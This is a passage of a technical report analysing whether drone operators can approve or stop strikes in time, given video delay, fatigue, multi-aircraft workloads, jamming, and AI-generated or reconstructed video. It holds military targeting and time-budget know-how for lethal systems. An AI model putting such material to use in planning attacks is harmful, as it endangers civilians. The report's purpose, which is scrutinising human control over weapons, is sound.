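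A threshold from one of these experiments should therefore not be used in a specification for another task unless the speed of the scene, how often the operator must act and the operator's training all match.

### Constant and varying delay

An operator can learn to allow for a constant delay as long as a car keeps the same speed and direction. If the delay varies between 0.8 and 2.0 s, a car travelling at 15 m/s could be anywhere from 12 to 30 m ahead of its position on the screen.

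Varying delay can also change how the scene seems to move. If the control station shows each frame as soon as it arrives,

apparent speed = true speed × (1 − change in delay per second)

Suppose a car is traveling at a steady 15 m/s and the delay grows from 1.0 to 1.5 s over two seconds. On the display, the car seems to slow to about 11 m/s. If the delay returns to 1.0 s over the next second, the car seems to speed up to 22.5 m/s. A supervisor might think the driver braked at a checkpoint and then fled. A receiver buffer can prevent these false changes in speed if it holds frames long enough.

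There is less evidence on jitter than on constant delay. Chen and colleagues added jitter of 20, 50 and 80 ms to a delay of 200 ms each way and found no significant change in completion time. These variations are small compared with the freezes and queues that can occur on a military link.

### What an old picture can still show

A constant delay does not blur the picture, so an operator can identify a car in a sharp frame just as well when the frame is ten seconds old, and the identification will still be correct. Judgments about where people are and what they are doing can be out of date within a second. After 1.0 s, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s has moved 1.4 m, and a driver who was sitting still may have started to open the door.

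The picture covers much more than 15 m around the car, so it may already show the stretch of road that the car has since reached. The operator can check the road ahead, but sees the people there as they were when the camera captured the frame. Someone who stepped out of a doorway afterwards will not be on the screen.

If people enter the danger area at random, the chance that at least one has done so since the camera captured the frame is

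P = 1 − e^(−D/M)

If people enter the target area at random, one every 20 s on average, the chance that someone enters during the picture delay, unseen by the operator, is 5% with a delay of 1.0 s and 26% with a delay of 6.0 s. A quiet rural road and a busy market may therefore need different limits on picture delay, even with the same camera and target. The chance grows further while the operator decides and the command travels, so both times also count in working out whether there is time to approve or stop the action.

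### Feeds from different moments

Operators often compare the video with a map, a voice report or a second camera. Each source may have a different delay, so the screen can show events from different moments as if they happened at the same time.

In the example, suppose the aircraft's software sends the position of its target box separately from the video, and the box arrives after 0.3 s while the video still takes 1.0 s. The box then appears 10.5 m, or more than two car lengths, ahead of the car being tracked and could land on another vehicle. A marker on a map would have the same error. The operator might conclude that the software had chosen the wrong car, or approve an attack on the car inside the box when the software was tracking the one behind it.

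Mismatched times can also cause errors in coordinates. The system locates an object by combining the object's place in the image with the camera's position and direction. If the camera is 1,000 m from the object and turning at 2 degrees a second, pairing a frame with a camera direction recorded one second later shifts the calculated position by about 35 m.

One moving car can look like two when an operator watches it on two video feeds with different delays. If one feed is 1.0 s old and the other 2.5 s old, a car traveling at 15 m/s appears in places 22.5 m apart. Radio reports can cause similar confusion. If a ground observer reports that the driver is getting out while the delayed video still shows a closed door, the operator may think the observer is watching a different vehicle.

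Sound that arrives before the picture can also help. Two participants in the surgery experiment were in the same room as the robot and used the noise of its motors to judge when it had responded. A remote operator would not have that clue. In 1970, Black had prevented participants from using such noise by playing white noise through their headsets.

The control station can line up feeds if each item carries its capture time, but it must then delay the faster feeds to match the slowest. If it instead shows the newest data from each feed, the operator needs to see how old each feed's data is.

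### How much evidence exists on delayed interpretation

Very little research isolates the effect of delay on interpretation. The closest human experiment is *Quantifying Operational Constraints of Low-Latency Telerobotics for Planetary Surface Operations* (Mellinkoff and Bailey, 2017), which delayed only the video. Two operators drove a rover around a bowl-shaped site to look for painted rocks, and had to identify a particular colour and symbol. They made 44 searches with a delay of at most 0.4 s and 44 with a delay of 2.6 s. The mean time to find the rock rose from 188 to 470 (presumably seconds) with the longer delay.

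Most of that increase probably came from steering, because the operators had to drive the rover and point one of its cameras with joysticks, and the delay affected every movement. The increase was 282 s, whereas the extra 2.2 s of delay would have added only 2.2 s to each search if it had merely postponed the moment when the operator saw the rock. Mellinkoff and Bailey did not report whether the delay led people to misidentify rocks. The rocks stayed still, so the experiment also could not show how people judge a changing scene.

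Southern's simulation came closer to supervision, but it involved neither human operators nor delayed video.

Small fields of view, delays and low update rates make it very difficult to steer a drone's camera from its pictures alone, according to Veltman and Oving in *Augmenting camera images for operators of unmanned aerial vehicles*. *Human factors issues in UAV platform and sensor control* reports that graphical overlays and prediction can partly compensate for poor images. Thirtyacre also recommends a display that predicts how the aircraft will respond.

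Prediction helps with steering because the computer has the operator's latest commands. The mini-RPV symbols that showed where the camera would point next used those commands. A computer can also estimate where a car will be if the driver keeps going straight, but it cannot show a turn the driver has just made or a person who has just appeared.

Researchers could directly measure how delay affects interpretation by showing people scenes at different delays, without letting them steer, and checking whether their answers about each scene were still true when they gave them.

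## Working out whether the operator can approve or stop an action in time

An operator can stop an action only if the command reaches the system before the action becomes irreversible. The time budget checks this by adding up everything that has to happen first:

picture delay + time to notice + time to decide + command delay < time available

The two delays should be measured over the whole path, using the real link. The time to notice runs from when the event appears on the screen until the operator realises it may matter. It depends on where the operator is looking and whether an alarm sounds. The time to decide runs from then until the operator presses the key, and may include zooming in, checking a map or asking a commander. Only trials with people doing the same task can supply the times to notice and decide.

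The time available starts when the event happens in front of the sensor and ends at the last moment when a command can still change the outcome, which is often well before impact. If a missile can turn away from its target until 5 s before impact, the time available ends at that point. For an unguided bomb, it ends at release.

### Approving an attack on the moving car

Suppose the example operator takes 2 s to notice that the software has marked the car and 4 s to decide. In human-in-the-loop mode, the total is 1.0 + 2 + 4 + 0.5 = 7.5 s. The car travels 112.5 m in that time, almost the full 128 m width of the picture. A tracker on the aircraft may still be following the car, so the attack could hit the right vehicle.

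However, the evidence for the approval is 7.5 s old by the time the command takes effect. If one person enters the danger area every 20 s on average, there is a 31% chance that somebody has arrived in that time. An operator who watches the live picture until pressing the key can reduce this chance to 7%, because the only period they cannot see is the 1.5 s of combined picture and command delay. They may still fail to notice someone who appears on the screen just before the key press. An operator who spends the 4 s studying a still close-up of the car loses most of this benefit, so the display should keep the live picture beside any still image.

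A late approval should do no harm if the system rejects it. The control station could tag each approval with the capture time of the frame on the screen, and the aircraft could reject any approval whose frame is more than 3 s old. With the example delays, the frame is 1.5 s old when the approval arrives, so the aircraft would accept the approval.

### Stopping an attack on the moving car

Suppose the aircraft is in human-on-the-loop mode, and it marks the car and attacks 10 s later unless the operator stops it. The table shows the time budget for the normal link and a poor one.

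| | Normal link | Poor link |
|---|---|---|
| Picture delay | 1.0 s | 3.0 s |
| Noticing | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Deciding | 4.0 s | 4.0 s |
| Command delay | 0.5 s | 1.5 s |
| **Total** | **7.5 s** | **10.5 s** |
| Margin in a 10 s window | 2.5 s | −0.5 s |

On the poor link, the stop arrives 0.5 s too late, although the operator responded just as quickly. The operator presses the key 9.0 s after the aircraft marked the car, when only 1.0 s remains and the command needs 1.5 s to take effect. Because the picture on the screen is 3.0 s old, a countdown that is part of the video would still show 4 s, which could suggest that there was time to spare. A countdown should instead show the time left to press the key, which on this link runs out 8.5 s after the aircraft marks the car.

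The operator has the full 10 s only if the mistake is visible from the start. If a pedestrian steps into the danger area 6 s before the attack, the operator has 6 s to stop it but needs 7.5 s even on the normal link.

### Why slow cases decide the answer

A margin of 2.5 s may be too small, because it is based on the operator always taking 6 s. Southern's log-normal curves suggest that some responses will take much longer. Suppose the total time to notice and decide follows such a curve, with a mean of 6 s and a standard deviation of 3 s.

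| | Normal link | Poor link |
|---|---|---|
| Time left for the operator in a 10 s window | 8.5 s | 5.5 s |
| Stops that arrive too late | 17% | 48% |
| Window needed for 95% to arrive in time | 13.2 s | 16.2 s |
| Window needed for 99% to arrive in time | 17.6 s | 20.6 s |

About one in six attempts to stop the action would fail on the normal link. To reduce failures to one in a hundred, the window would have to be extended from 10 s to more than 17 s.

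The assumed spread in response times is plausible. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) list response times from 28 experimental conditions in which drivers took back control of an automated car. The standard deviation ranged from 26 to 61% of the mean. They warn that a time budget based on the mean can leave slower drivers too little time to avoid a crash.

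Some frames also take longer than usual to arrive. An operator who relies on a frame that took 6.0 s to arrive needs 12.5 s in total. Long delays and slow judgments can coincide, because a weak signal may damage the picture as well as delay it, and a damaged picture takes longer to judge.

### Missed events during long watches

An operator who never notices the problem cannot stop the attack, however long the window is. If the operator fails to notice 10% of wrong attacks and responds to the rest with the spread of times above, the operator would stop only 75% of wrong attacks in time on the normal link.

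In *Vigilance and Automation Dependence in Operation of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wohleber and colleagues (2019) tested a task much like approving an attack. For two hours, 131 psychology students supervised four simulated drones. About every two minutes, they received a still image of tanks, with red boxes around those that software classed as enemy. Friendly and enemy tanks differed slightly in their proportions and gun length. Participants had 20 s to confirm or change the software's recommendation on whether to authorise the strike. The recommendations were right 86.7% of the time for one group and 60% for the other.

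Participants' accuracy fell over the two hours, especially with the less reliable software. They also agreed with the software less often as time went on, contrary to one of the study's hypotheses. A tired operator may therefore reject good recommendations as well as accept bad ones.

The task required an answer to every image, so participants had regular work. An operator who only has to step in when something goes wrong may have nothing to do for hours. Earlier experiments that Wohleber and colleagues review suggest that this difference matters. In one, people became worse at detecting threat warnings during a task lasting about half an hour. The decline disappeared in a follow-up where they could destroy each threat they detected.

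Soldiers' performance can fall even sooner. *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations* (Kelley, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) tested 22 US soldiers on a four-hour simulated drone mission. Performance began to decline after 15 minutes and levelled off by 45 minutes, whether the soldiers handled 4 events a minute or 19. The study found insufficient evidence that adding a second task or special lighting helped, but the pandemic limited the number of participants, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected. Drone operators often work eight-hour shifts, so if the same pattern holds, they could spend most of a shift performing at the lower level.

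Even four events a minute is far more than a supervisor of reliable automation would see. According to *Underload on the Road*, attention is more likely to decline when people are watching for rare events. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes how people who work with systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error.

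Some operators are already tired when they start searching images for threats. In undersea threat detection, they first have to deploy and monitor the autonomous vehicles that collect the images, as *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* explains.

Operators who have only been monitoring an automated system can take longer both to notice a failure and to decide how to respond. They may struggle to work out the cause and choose the right response, according to *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*.

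### Regaining awareness after passive monitoring

These military studies provide more evidence about errors than about how long people take to regain awareness. Researchers have measured that time much more often in automated cars, where a driver who has been reading or watching a film suddenly has to take over.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The mean takeover times averaged 2.72 s but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s. When the mean was longer, takeover times usually varied more. Individual drivers could be much slower than the mean, and Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that collisions come from such outliers.

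The next table shows how conditions within the same experiment changed the mean takeover time.

| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Sound or vibration alert, compared with a visual alert alone | −1.41 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Any alert, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | +1.33 s |
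| Longer time budget, compared with a shorter one | +1.35 s |

If the first result applied to the example operator, adding a sound to a silent alert would save more time than eliminating the picture delay. However, only a few studies support that figure or the one for closed eyes. The last row shows that people use some of any extra time they have, so making a window 3 s longer may add less than 3 s to the margin.

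Takeover time ends too early to show whether the driver understands the situation. Liang and colleagues measure it up to the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake by more than 10%. In one experiment they review, drivers who had 7 s to take over did so after 2.89 s on average but still had low situation awareness. Across the studies they tabulate, researchers recommended giving drivers 5 to 15 s, several times the usual takeover time. If drivers are given much longer, they may mistake the early request for a false alarm.

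A supervisor's task is in some ways harder than a driver's. The driver sees the road without delay, and a request to take over means the automation has reached its limit. Software that has misidentified an ordinary car as a target gives no such warning. It can alert the operator to every planned attack, but if most are correct, the operator may learn to ignore the alerts. The 2.72 s average is therefore a poor substitute for the 6 s in the example, and a buyer should treat it as an optimistic guide to how soon someone reacts to an alarm.

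### One operator, several systems

The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine* describes control stations in Ukraine from which one operator can manage several ground robots at once, because the robots partly steer themselves. This saves staff, but a second alert can arrive while the operator is dealing with the first.

Suppose each aircraft raises one alert a minute at random, and the operator handles alerts in order, taking exactly 6 s over each. On the normal link, an alert can wait up to 2.5 s before the stop comes too late. For waits of up to 6 s, queueing theory gives the chance of a longer wait as

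P(wait > t) = 1 − (1 − ρ)e^(λt)

where λ is the number of alerts per second and ρ is the share of time the operator is busy.

| Aircraft | Share of time busy | Alerts that wait too long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6% |
| 2 | 20% | 13% |
| 4 | 40% | 29% |
| 8 | 80% | 72% |

With four aircraft, the operator is free more than half the time but would be too late for 29% of alerts. A workload figure alone would not show this delay problem. The percentage would be higher if the calculation included variation in people's response times.

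Wohleber and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment with the same simulator in a much busier setting, where overload tended to make people less accurate, more likely to neglect the surveillance tasks and less willing to use the automation. Operators also have duties besides watching for wrong targets. In an older arrangement described in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, they had to compare the aircraft's health readings with a manufacturer's checklist by hand while flying the mission.

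### The case for override as a real safeguard

In GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, an interviewee describes drones that could find, identify and attack a target on their own. Ukrainian forces do not allow this because the software still makes too many mistakes, and the common view among them is that a human must be able to intervene. An override can prevent more mistaken attacks when the software produces false targets more often.

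Supporters of override can also point out that the system's designers choose the window. In the example, the aircraft could measure the current delays and wait long enough for 95% of stop commands to arrive. It would wait 13.2 s on the normal link and 16.2 s on the poor one, during which the car would travel 198 m or 243 m. The aircraft could also cancel the attack if the picture gets too old or the control station stops responding, so a broken link would prevent an attack instead of letting it go ahead.

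To keep the operator alert, Cowen and Williams recommend regular practice with simulated critical events, and displays that make the user question the automation's plan. They also recommend that the automation warn the operator while it is compensating for a problem, because otherwise the system may seem to be working normally until it suddenly fails. An earlier warning gives the operator more time without delaying the attack.

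Even with these measures, an operator cannot stop every shot in time. An incoming drone flying at 50 m/s covers 375 m in the 7.5 s that the example operator needs. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval for each interception during a mass drone attack could lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire under rules set in advance. The operator of such a system might be too late to stop one wrong interception but could still switch the system off before the next. The Cipher Brief would keep individual human approval for slower, high-stakes decisions.

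### How speed, volume and lost links can defeat it

At the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, held in Washington in September 2026, witnesses challenged the value of human approval. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) quotes the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said AI had shortened decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and questioned whether someone supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA added that this speed makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised judgment before a strike.

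The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told senators in spring 2026 that humans make the decisions and AI does not make lethal ones. But Lyngaas (2026) explains in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the law makes commanders responsible for strikes without setting explicit limits on where they may use AI. A commander can therefore be responsible for a strike that an operator approved without having time to check it.

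More time would not help if the display lacked the necessary information. The commission opened the hearing with a case from Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. Squad leader Nick Ellison saw two young men firing a machine gun from a car, noticed panic on one man's face and ordered the soldiers to hold fire. The men were a groom's brothers, firing to celebrate his wedding. In the example picture, a person is only 5 pixels across, so the operator could not see such an expression, however much time they had.

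Jamming can also prevent an operator from stopping an attack. La Tercera's *Guerra autónoma* quotes former CIA director David Petraeus and Isaac Flanagan, who argue that no commander in Ukraine can count on continuous human control. If a system cancels its attack whenever it loses the link, an enemy can defeat it by jamming, but if it carries on, the operator cannot stop it. The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones* describes drones that lock onto a target and continue after losing the signal, although Kyiv says that humans must make every decision to strike. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) reports that some long-range drones switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach.

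If the link fails 20 s before impact and one person enters the area every 20 s on average, there is a 63% chance that someone enters after the operator can no longer stop the attack. This can happen even if the original decision was careful and correct.

The operator of a Russian drone that struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 apparently could not intervene after launch. The drone killed three civilians, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. Ukrainian specialists who examined the wreckage of that drone and others found cameras and a small computer, but no antenna for contact with an operator. They believe that an operator chose the petrol station in advance and that the software was to pick the exact target, such as a propane tank, on arrival. Ukraine is also testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets.

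Supporters and critics of override could test their claims against records from real operations. At the hearing, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace urged the Pentagon to review whether AI-assisted systems had correctly identified their targets. Those reviews could also count how many mistaken attacks operators had time to stop and how many they did stop. The times of key presses would help show whether operators checked the targets before approving attacks. If people in trials need about 4 s to judge a vehicle, and hundreds of recorded approvals came within 1 s of the alert, the operators were probably not checking.

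## Choosing between a sharper picture and a more recent one

On a limited data link, every bit that sharpens one frame delays the frames behind it. The average number of bits available for each pixel is

bits per pixel = link rate / (width × height × frame rate)

The example aircraft sends 27.6 million pixels a second over a 3 Mbit/s link, which leaves 0.11 bits per pixel. Sending 15 frames a second instead of 30 doubles that to 0.22. But larger frames take longer to send. A frame of 100,000 bits takes 33 ms, and one of 300,000 bits takes 100 ms. Each frame also stays on the screen longer at the lower rate, so the operator sees an older picture on average.

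The table compares five ways to use the same link. The compression ratios are relative to 12 bits per pixel, the amount left after the encoder discards colour detail in the 4:2:0 format.

| Setting | Bits per pixel | Compression ratio | Time to send a frame | Increase in average picture age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1280 by 720, 30 frames a second | 0.11 | 111:1 | 33 ms | None |
| 1280 by 720, 15 frames a second | 0.22 | 55:1 | 67 ms | 0.05 s |
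| 1280 by 720, 10 frames a second | 0.33 | 37:1 | 100 ms | 0.10 s |
| 640 by 360, 30 frames a second | 0.43 | 28:1 | 33 ms | None |
| 1280 by 720, 1 frame a second | 3.3 | 3.7:1 | 1.0 s | 1.45 s |

At 10 frames a second, each pixel gets three times as many bits, but the picture is 0.1 s older, during which the car travels 1.5 m. The extra 0.1 s would add only a tenth to the 1.0 s delay of a satellite link, but it would more than double the 80 ms delay of a wired link.

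For live video used in control or safety, the Range Commanders Council's 2012 guide recommends compression of 20:1 to 40:1. It associates 30:1 with delays under 0.2 s, 90:1 with 0.5 to 1.0 s and 120:1 with more than 1.0 s. The longer delays probably come from the settings engineers use to reach high ratios, such as B frames, and codecs have improved since 2012. But the example's 111:1 is still far above the recommended range. Reducing the video to either 10 frames a second or a quarter of the pixels would bring the ratio within that range.

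Lowering the frame rate improves quality less than the table suggests, because successive frames differ more and the encoder saves less data by comparing them. Lowering the resolution to 640 by 360 pixels cuts the predicted probability of identifying the car to 0.59.

No fixed setting suits a link whose capacity keeps changing. *H.264 Format/Bitrate/Quality Tradeoff Study* (Kopansky, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2010) reports that air-to-ground capacity can vary dramatically over short periods. Suppose the example link drops to 1 Mbit/s for 3 s while the encoder keeps producing 3 Mbit/s. This leaves a backlog of 6 Mbit, or 2 s of video. When the link recovers, new video uses all its capacity, so the backlog never clears and the picture stays 2 s late. To remove the delay, the encoder has to reduce its output temporarily, or the system has to discard the waiting frames and restart from a complete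 frame.

### Codecs, buffers and retransmission

Codecs that compare many frames need the fewest bits. *The MPEG Handbook* estimates that coding every frame alone takes about two and a half times the bit rate of full bidirectional coding with B frames. On the example link, frames coded alone would look roughly as good as bidirectional video coded at 1.2 Mbit/s.

However, frames vary less in size when each is coded alone. In Cisco's laboratory tests of a video-conferencing system, whole frames averaged about eight times the size of predicted ones. If the example encoder sent one whole frame a second at that ratio, the whole frame would take 0.22 s to send and each of the others 0.03 s. Coding each frame alone also confines transmission damage to that frame.

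TV Technology's *Comparing JPEG 2000 and MPEG* reports a delay of about 1 s with predictive coding, roughly ten times that of JPEG 2000, which codes each frame alone. But the test was for broadcasters, and JPEG 2000 ran at 90 Mbit/s, 30 times the capacity of the example link. Predictive coding can also be much faster. Lv and colleagues' H.264 hardware processed a frame in 4 to 20 ms. For low-delay video, the Range Commanders Council recommends coding each frame alone if the link allows. Otherwise, it recommends following each whole frame with four to six P frames and avoiding B frames.

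Buffers add more delay than any other part of a video codec, according to Design & Reuse's *Understanding*, a guide to latency in video compression. Engineers often specify buffer size in frames, so a three-frame buffer holds 0.1 s of video at 30 frames a second but 0.3 s at 10. Lowering the frame rate can therefore add more delay than the table shows.

A larger receiver buffer gives smoother motion but an older picture. Suppose again that 90% of frames arrive in 0.8 s, 8% in 2.0 s and 2% in 6.0 s. If the control station shows every frame when it is 2.0 s old, 98% arrive on time and the car's apparent speed is correct almost all the time. But the car is then 30 m ahead of its position on the screen, compared with 12 m for most frames without the buffer. An operator who is steering needs the newest frame as soon as it arrives, but one judging whether a car has braked may do better with the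 buffer.

Retransmission also makes the picture more complete but adds delay. Haivision's *SRT Gets the Seal of Approval* reports that the 2021 US motion imagery profile allows a retransmission protocol called SRT. Haivision developed SRT and sells equipment that uses it, so its praise for the protocol's reliability is not independent evidence.

If each frame is sent as nine packets, a link that loses 1% of packets at random leaves about one frame in 12 incomplete. One round of retransmission reduces that to about one in 1,100. Over a geostationary satellite, each round takes at least 0.48 s, and the buffer has to hold every frame that long to keep the motion even. The example delay budget allows only 150 ms for repair, so retransmission would raise the picture delay from 1.0 s to at least 1.33 s. Over a short radio link, a retransmission might take only a few hundredths of a second.

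### Close-ups and still images

Mobility Engineering Technology's *Eyes In The Sky* explains that small drones can now carry cameras that produce far more data than their transmitters can send. One answer is to send the part of the scene that matters at the highest resolution the channel can deliver and code the rest more coarsely, as TV Technology's *Matching temporal and spatial resolution* suggests.

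In the example, a box of 200 by 200 pixels around the car covers 20 m by 20 m of ground but only 4% of the picture. Giving the box 0.5 bits per pixel, nearly five times the average, uses 20,000 of the 100,000 bits in each frame and leaves the rest of the picture with only 16% fewer bits than if they were spread evenly.

Software usually chooses which region to show sharply, and it risks marking the wrong car. The operator would then get a sharp view of that car and a poorer view of everything else. Even a bystander 12 m to one side of the car would be outside the region. The region should therefore cover the whole area the weapon could harm, even if that leaves fewer bits for the car.

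A still close-up takes little time to send. The Range Commanders Council considers JPEG 2000 compression of up to 10:1 "visually lossless". At that ratio, a full-colour still of the same box takes 96,000 bits, or 32 ms of the link's time, about the same as one ordinary video frame. The still is good for identification but quickly goes out of date. *Motion Imagery Formal Definition*, a US briefing page, classes anything below one frame a second as still imagery. At one frame a second, the example car moves 15 m between pictures.

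| Task | Settings that suit it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a vehicle or camera | Lower resolution, no B frames, small buffer, late frames discarded | Too little detail for identification |
| Identifying an object | Still close-ups, low frame rate, retransmission | Each picture shows one past moment |
| Watching for change | Continuous wide view, at least 10 frames a second, buffer just long enough to keep motion even | Less detail on any one object |

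An operator approving an attack has to both identify the target and watch for change, and so needs a sharp still and live video side by side. The calculation above shows that even the example link can carry both.

### Predictive displays

A predictive display uses delayed pictures to estimate what the scene looks like now. Earlier versions calculate how the view should shift as the vehicle or camera moves. Newer ones use AI to generate the missing frames. If the picture is eight frames old, the software generates the next eight and shows the last one.

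Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation*, tested five publicly released video models on simulated driving at 15 frames a second. Each model had to predict eight frames (0.53 s), which is about half the picture delay in the example. None combined the accuracy, stability and speed needed. The most accurate, LTX 2B, took about 25 s to generate the eight frames, and the example car would travel 380 m in that time. The fastest, Stable Video Diffusion, was about 20 times too slow, and at low resolution its pictures drifted towards a generic scene.

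Khalil and Kwon ran the models unmodified on one graphics card, so their results do not rule out a model trained and optimised for the task. They also did not compare the predictions with leaving the last real frame on the screen, so even the best model they tested might be no better than the delayed picture.

Their accuracy measure, the average error per pixel, would also barely change if a model left a person out of the picture, which is the mistake that matters most to a supervisor. A person fills 25 of the 921,600 pixels in the example picture. Getting all 25 wrong by 100 brightness levels out of 255 would raise the average error by less than 0.003 of a level.

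Prediction has worked better where little moves on its own. In *Visual-Haptic Model Mediated Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound* (2025), 15 people each performed five remote scans. When a model at the operator's end provided a preview image, a 500 ms delay did not significantly change completion time or effort compared with no delay. A modest effect could have gone undetected in a group this small, but the result is plausible because the blood vessels the participants were looking for stay in place, unlike drivers and pedestrians.

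Suppose a display predicts that the example car will keep its speed, but the driver brakes at 4 m/s² just after the camera captures the frame. The prediction is 2 m too far ahead after 1.0 s and 62 m after 6.0 s, because the car stopped after 28 m. An operator who mistakes the prediction for an observation could approve an attack on an empty stretch of road, or conclude that the car had passed a crowd when it had stopped beside one. Drawing the prediction as a dashed outline over the real frame carries less risk than generating a picture, because the operator can still see what the camera recorded.

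### Synthetic scenes from maps

Control stations can also draw terrain, roads and landmarks from a database, either over the video or around it. *Simulation assessment of synthetic vision system concepts for UAV operations* (Calhoun, Draper and colleagues, 2006) found that such overlays could reduce workload and the time people took to designate points of interest with a drone's camera. They can also help operators keep their bearings when the video briefly degrades.

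*“Picture-in-Picture” Augmentation of UAV Workstation Video Display* describes a US Air Force experiment that surrounded the video with computer-drawn terrain. This cut the average time to designate a landmark by 60% and made errors in the position of the overlaid symbols matter less. But map databases contain landmarks, not parked motorcycles or children, so the same display could not help an operator find those.

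A synthetic scene can also draw attention away from the sensor. In *Evaluation of Alternate Concepts for Synthetic Vision Flight Displays*, Parrish, Busquets and colleagues (2003) asked 12 pilots to land a simulated airliner in very poor visibility. One display showed a clear computer-drawn airport, and pilots could switch on a coarse but correctly placed sensor image over it. In 24 approaches, a navigation error put the drawn runway over a taxiway or parking area.

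In four of the 24, pilots tried to land on the misplaced runway. Three apparently never noticed the problem, and the fourth had already reported that something looked wrong. The pilots had trained on these errors, and the ground had an artificial pattern to remind them that a computer had drawn it. They said the synthetic runway was so compelling that it was easy to ignore the sensor image.

A more advanced display automatically compared the sensor image with the drawn scene and warned of any mismatch. Pilots using it corrected the error and reached the right runway in all 24 approaches. That is strong evidence for an automatic check, but the researchers assumed the software would detect every misalignment at a set distance. Real software would sometimes miss one or raise a false alarm.

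### Warnings about old pictures

People are poor judges of delay, so an age reading in seconds gives them information they can't reliably get from the picture. The time budget should determine how old the picture can get before a warning appears. In the example's 10 s window, the operator needs 2 s to notice, 4 s to decide and 0.5 s for the command, which leaves 3.5 s for delay in the picture. If the picture is older than that, a typical response comes too late, so the warning should appear well before 3.5 s to allow for slower responses.

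The controller in *Ruggedized remote control display latency and loss of signal detection* can warn separately of a delay between the vehicle and the host computer and a delay between the host computer and the operator's handset. This helps the operator decide whether to move the antenna or check the local connection. The warnings are meant to stop people acting on old video, but the patent reports no trial of whether the warnings work.

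A warning can fail if it appears so often that operators ignore it, or if they can do nothing useful in response. It works better when the system also responds, for example by refusing approvals based on old frames or postponing an attack. A picture-age warning will not reveal a broken command link, because video can keep arriving after commands stop getting through. The aircraft therefore needs to confirm regularly that it is receiving commands, and the display should show the time of the last confirmation.

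### Moving fast control on board

Rapid corrections do not depend on the link if the aircraft makes them itself. The operator sets a goal, such as "follow this car", and the aircraft keeps the camera on it. The mini-RPV experiments support this approach. When the system held the view steady on the ground, operators could point the camera with only one frame every eight seconds.

*Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* also supports on-board control, since lane-keeping broke down with a few tenths of a second of delay. The simulation had no jitter, packet loss or traffic, so lane-keeping could fail at shorter delays on a real link. Mellinkoff and Bailey suggest, but did not test, a similar division of work in space, with a rover laying out a radio antenna by itself while astronauts watch and correct its mistakes.

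Delay can also cause errors in selecting a target. When the operator clicks on the example car, the frame on the screen is 1.0 s old, and the click takes another 0.5 s to reach the aircraft. If the aircraft applied the click to its current view of the road, it would select a point 22.5 m behind the car, perhaps on another vehicle. The control station should therefore send the frame number with the click, so that the aircraft can find the car in a stored copy of that frame and track it through later frames to its current position.

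On-board control fails when the software loses the car and follows a similar one. The operator cannot see the switch for at least 1.0 s, and may miss it if the new car is also in the middle of the picture. On-board control also makes the operator a monitor instead of a driver, and monitoring leads to lapses in attention. It removes delay from steering, but the operator still judges the scene from an old picture.

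### AI-enhanced and reconstructed video

AI can make a poor picture look sharp in several ways. Some software combines successive frames, which can recover real detail because each frame samples the scene at slightly different points. This works best when nothing in the scene moves. Other software sharpens or enlarges a single frame by adding detail that resembles its training images. Generative codecs send a compact description of the picture and create much of the picture itself at the receiving end.

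*Generative Video Compression* (2025) reports visually compelling results at 0.005 bits per pixel and describes a prototype for ships with limited satellite links. At that rate, the example video would need 138 kbit/s, less than a twentieth of its present link's capacity.

The saving comes partly from not sending fine detail. *Generative Latent Video Compression* (2025) uses its bits for structure and motion and leaves the decoder to synthesise the detail that makes a picture look realistic. Invented leaves or brickwork hardly matter in entertainment, but a supervisor may need the real detail to tell a rifle from a broom.

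*Mirage* (2026) rebuilds video from captions and degraded frames. Even when the frames were heavily degraded, to about 22 dB, captions kept more than 90% of their similarity in meaning. A picture at 22 dB loses more than seven levels of interpretability under the Motion Imagery Standards Board's equation. The two measures differ so much because a caption such as "a man standing beside a car" can stay the same when the man's face, clothing and hands all change. *Mirage* can also replace a person's identity to protect privacy.

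*LLMVC*, a codec published in November 2026, also uses text. A language model describes the video, and the descriptions are sent with the compressed data to guide reconstruction. If a description called a broom a rifle, the decoder might draw something more like a rifle, and the image would look to the operator like independent confirmation that the object was a rifle.

These errors can occur even in pictures that score well for perceived quality. *A Spatiotemporal Semantic Importance-Guided Unified Compression and Editing Framework for AI-Generated Videos* (2026) compared several generative codecs. Some earlier ones reproduced textures and backgrounds well, and sometimes scored best on a standard measure of perceived quality, but changed people's faces and identities. The comparison used AI-generated videos and was made to promote a new codec, so it does not show how often such changes would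 occur in drone footage.

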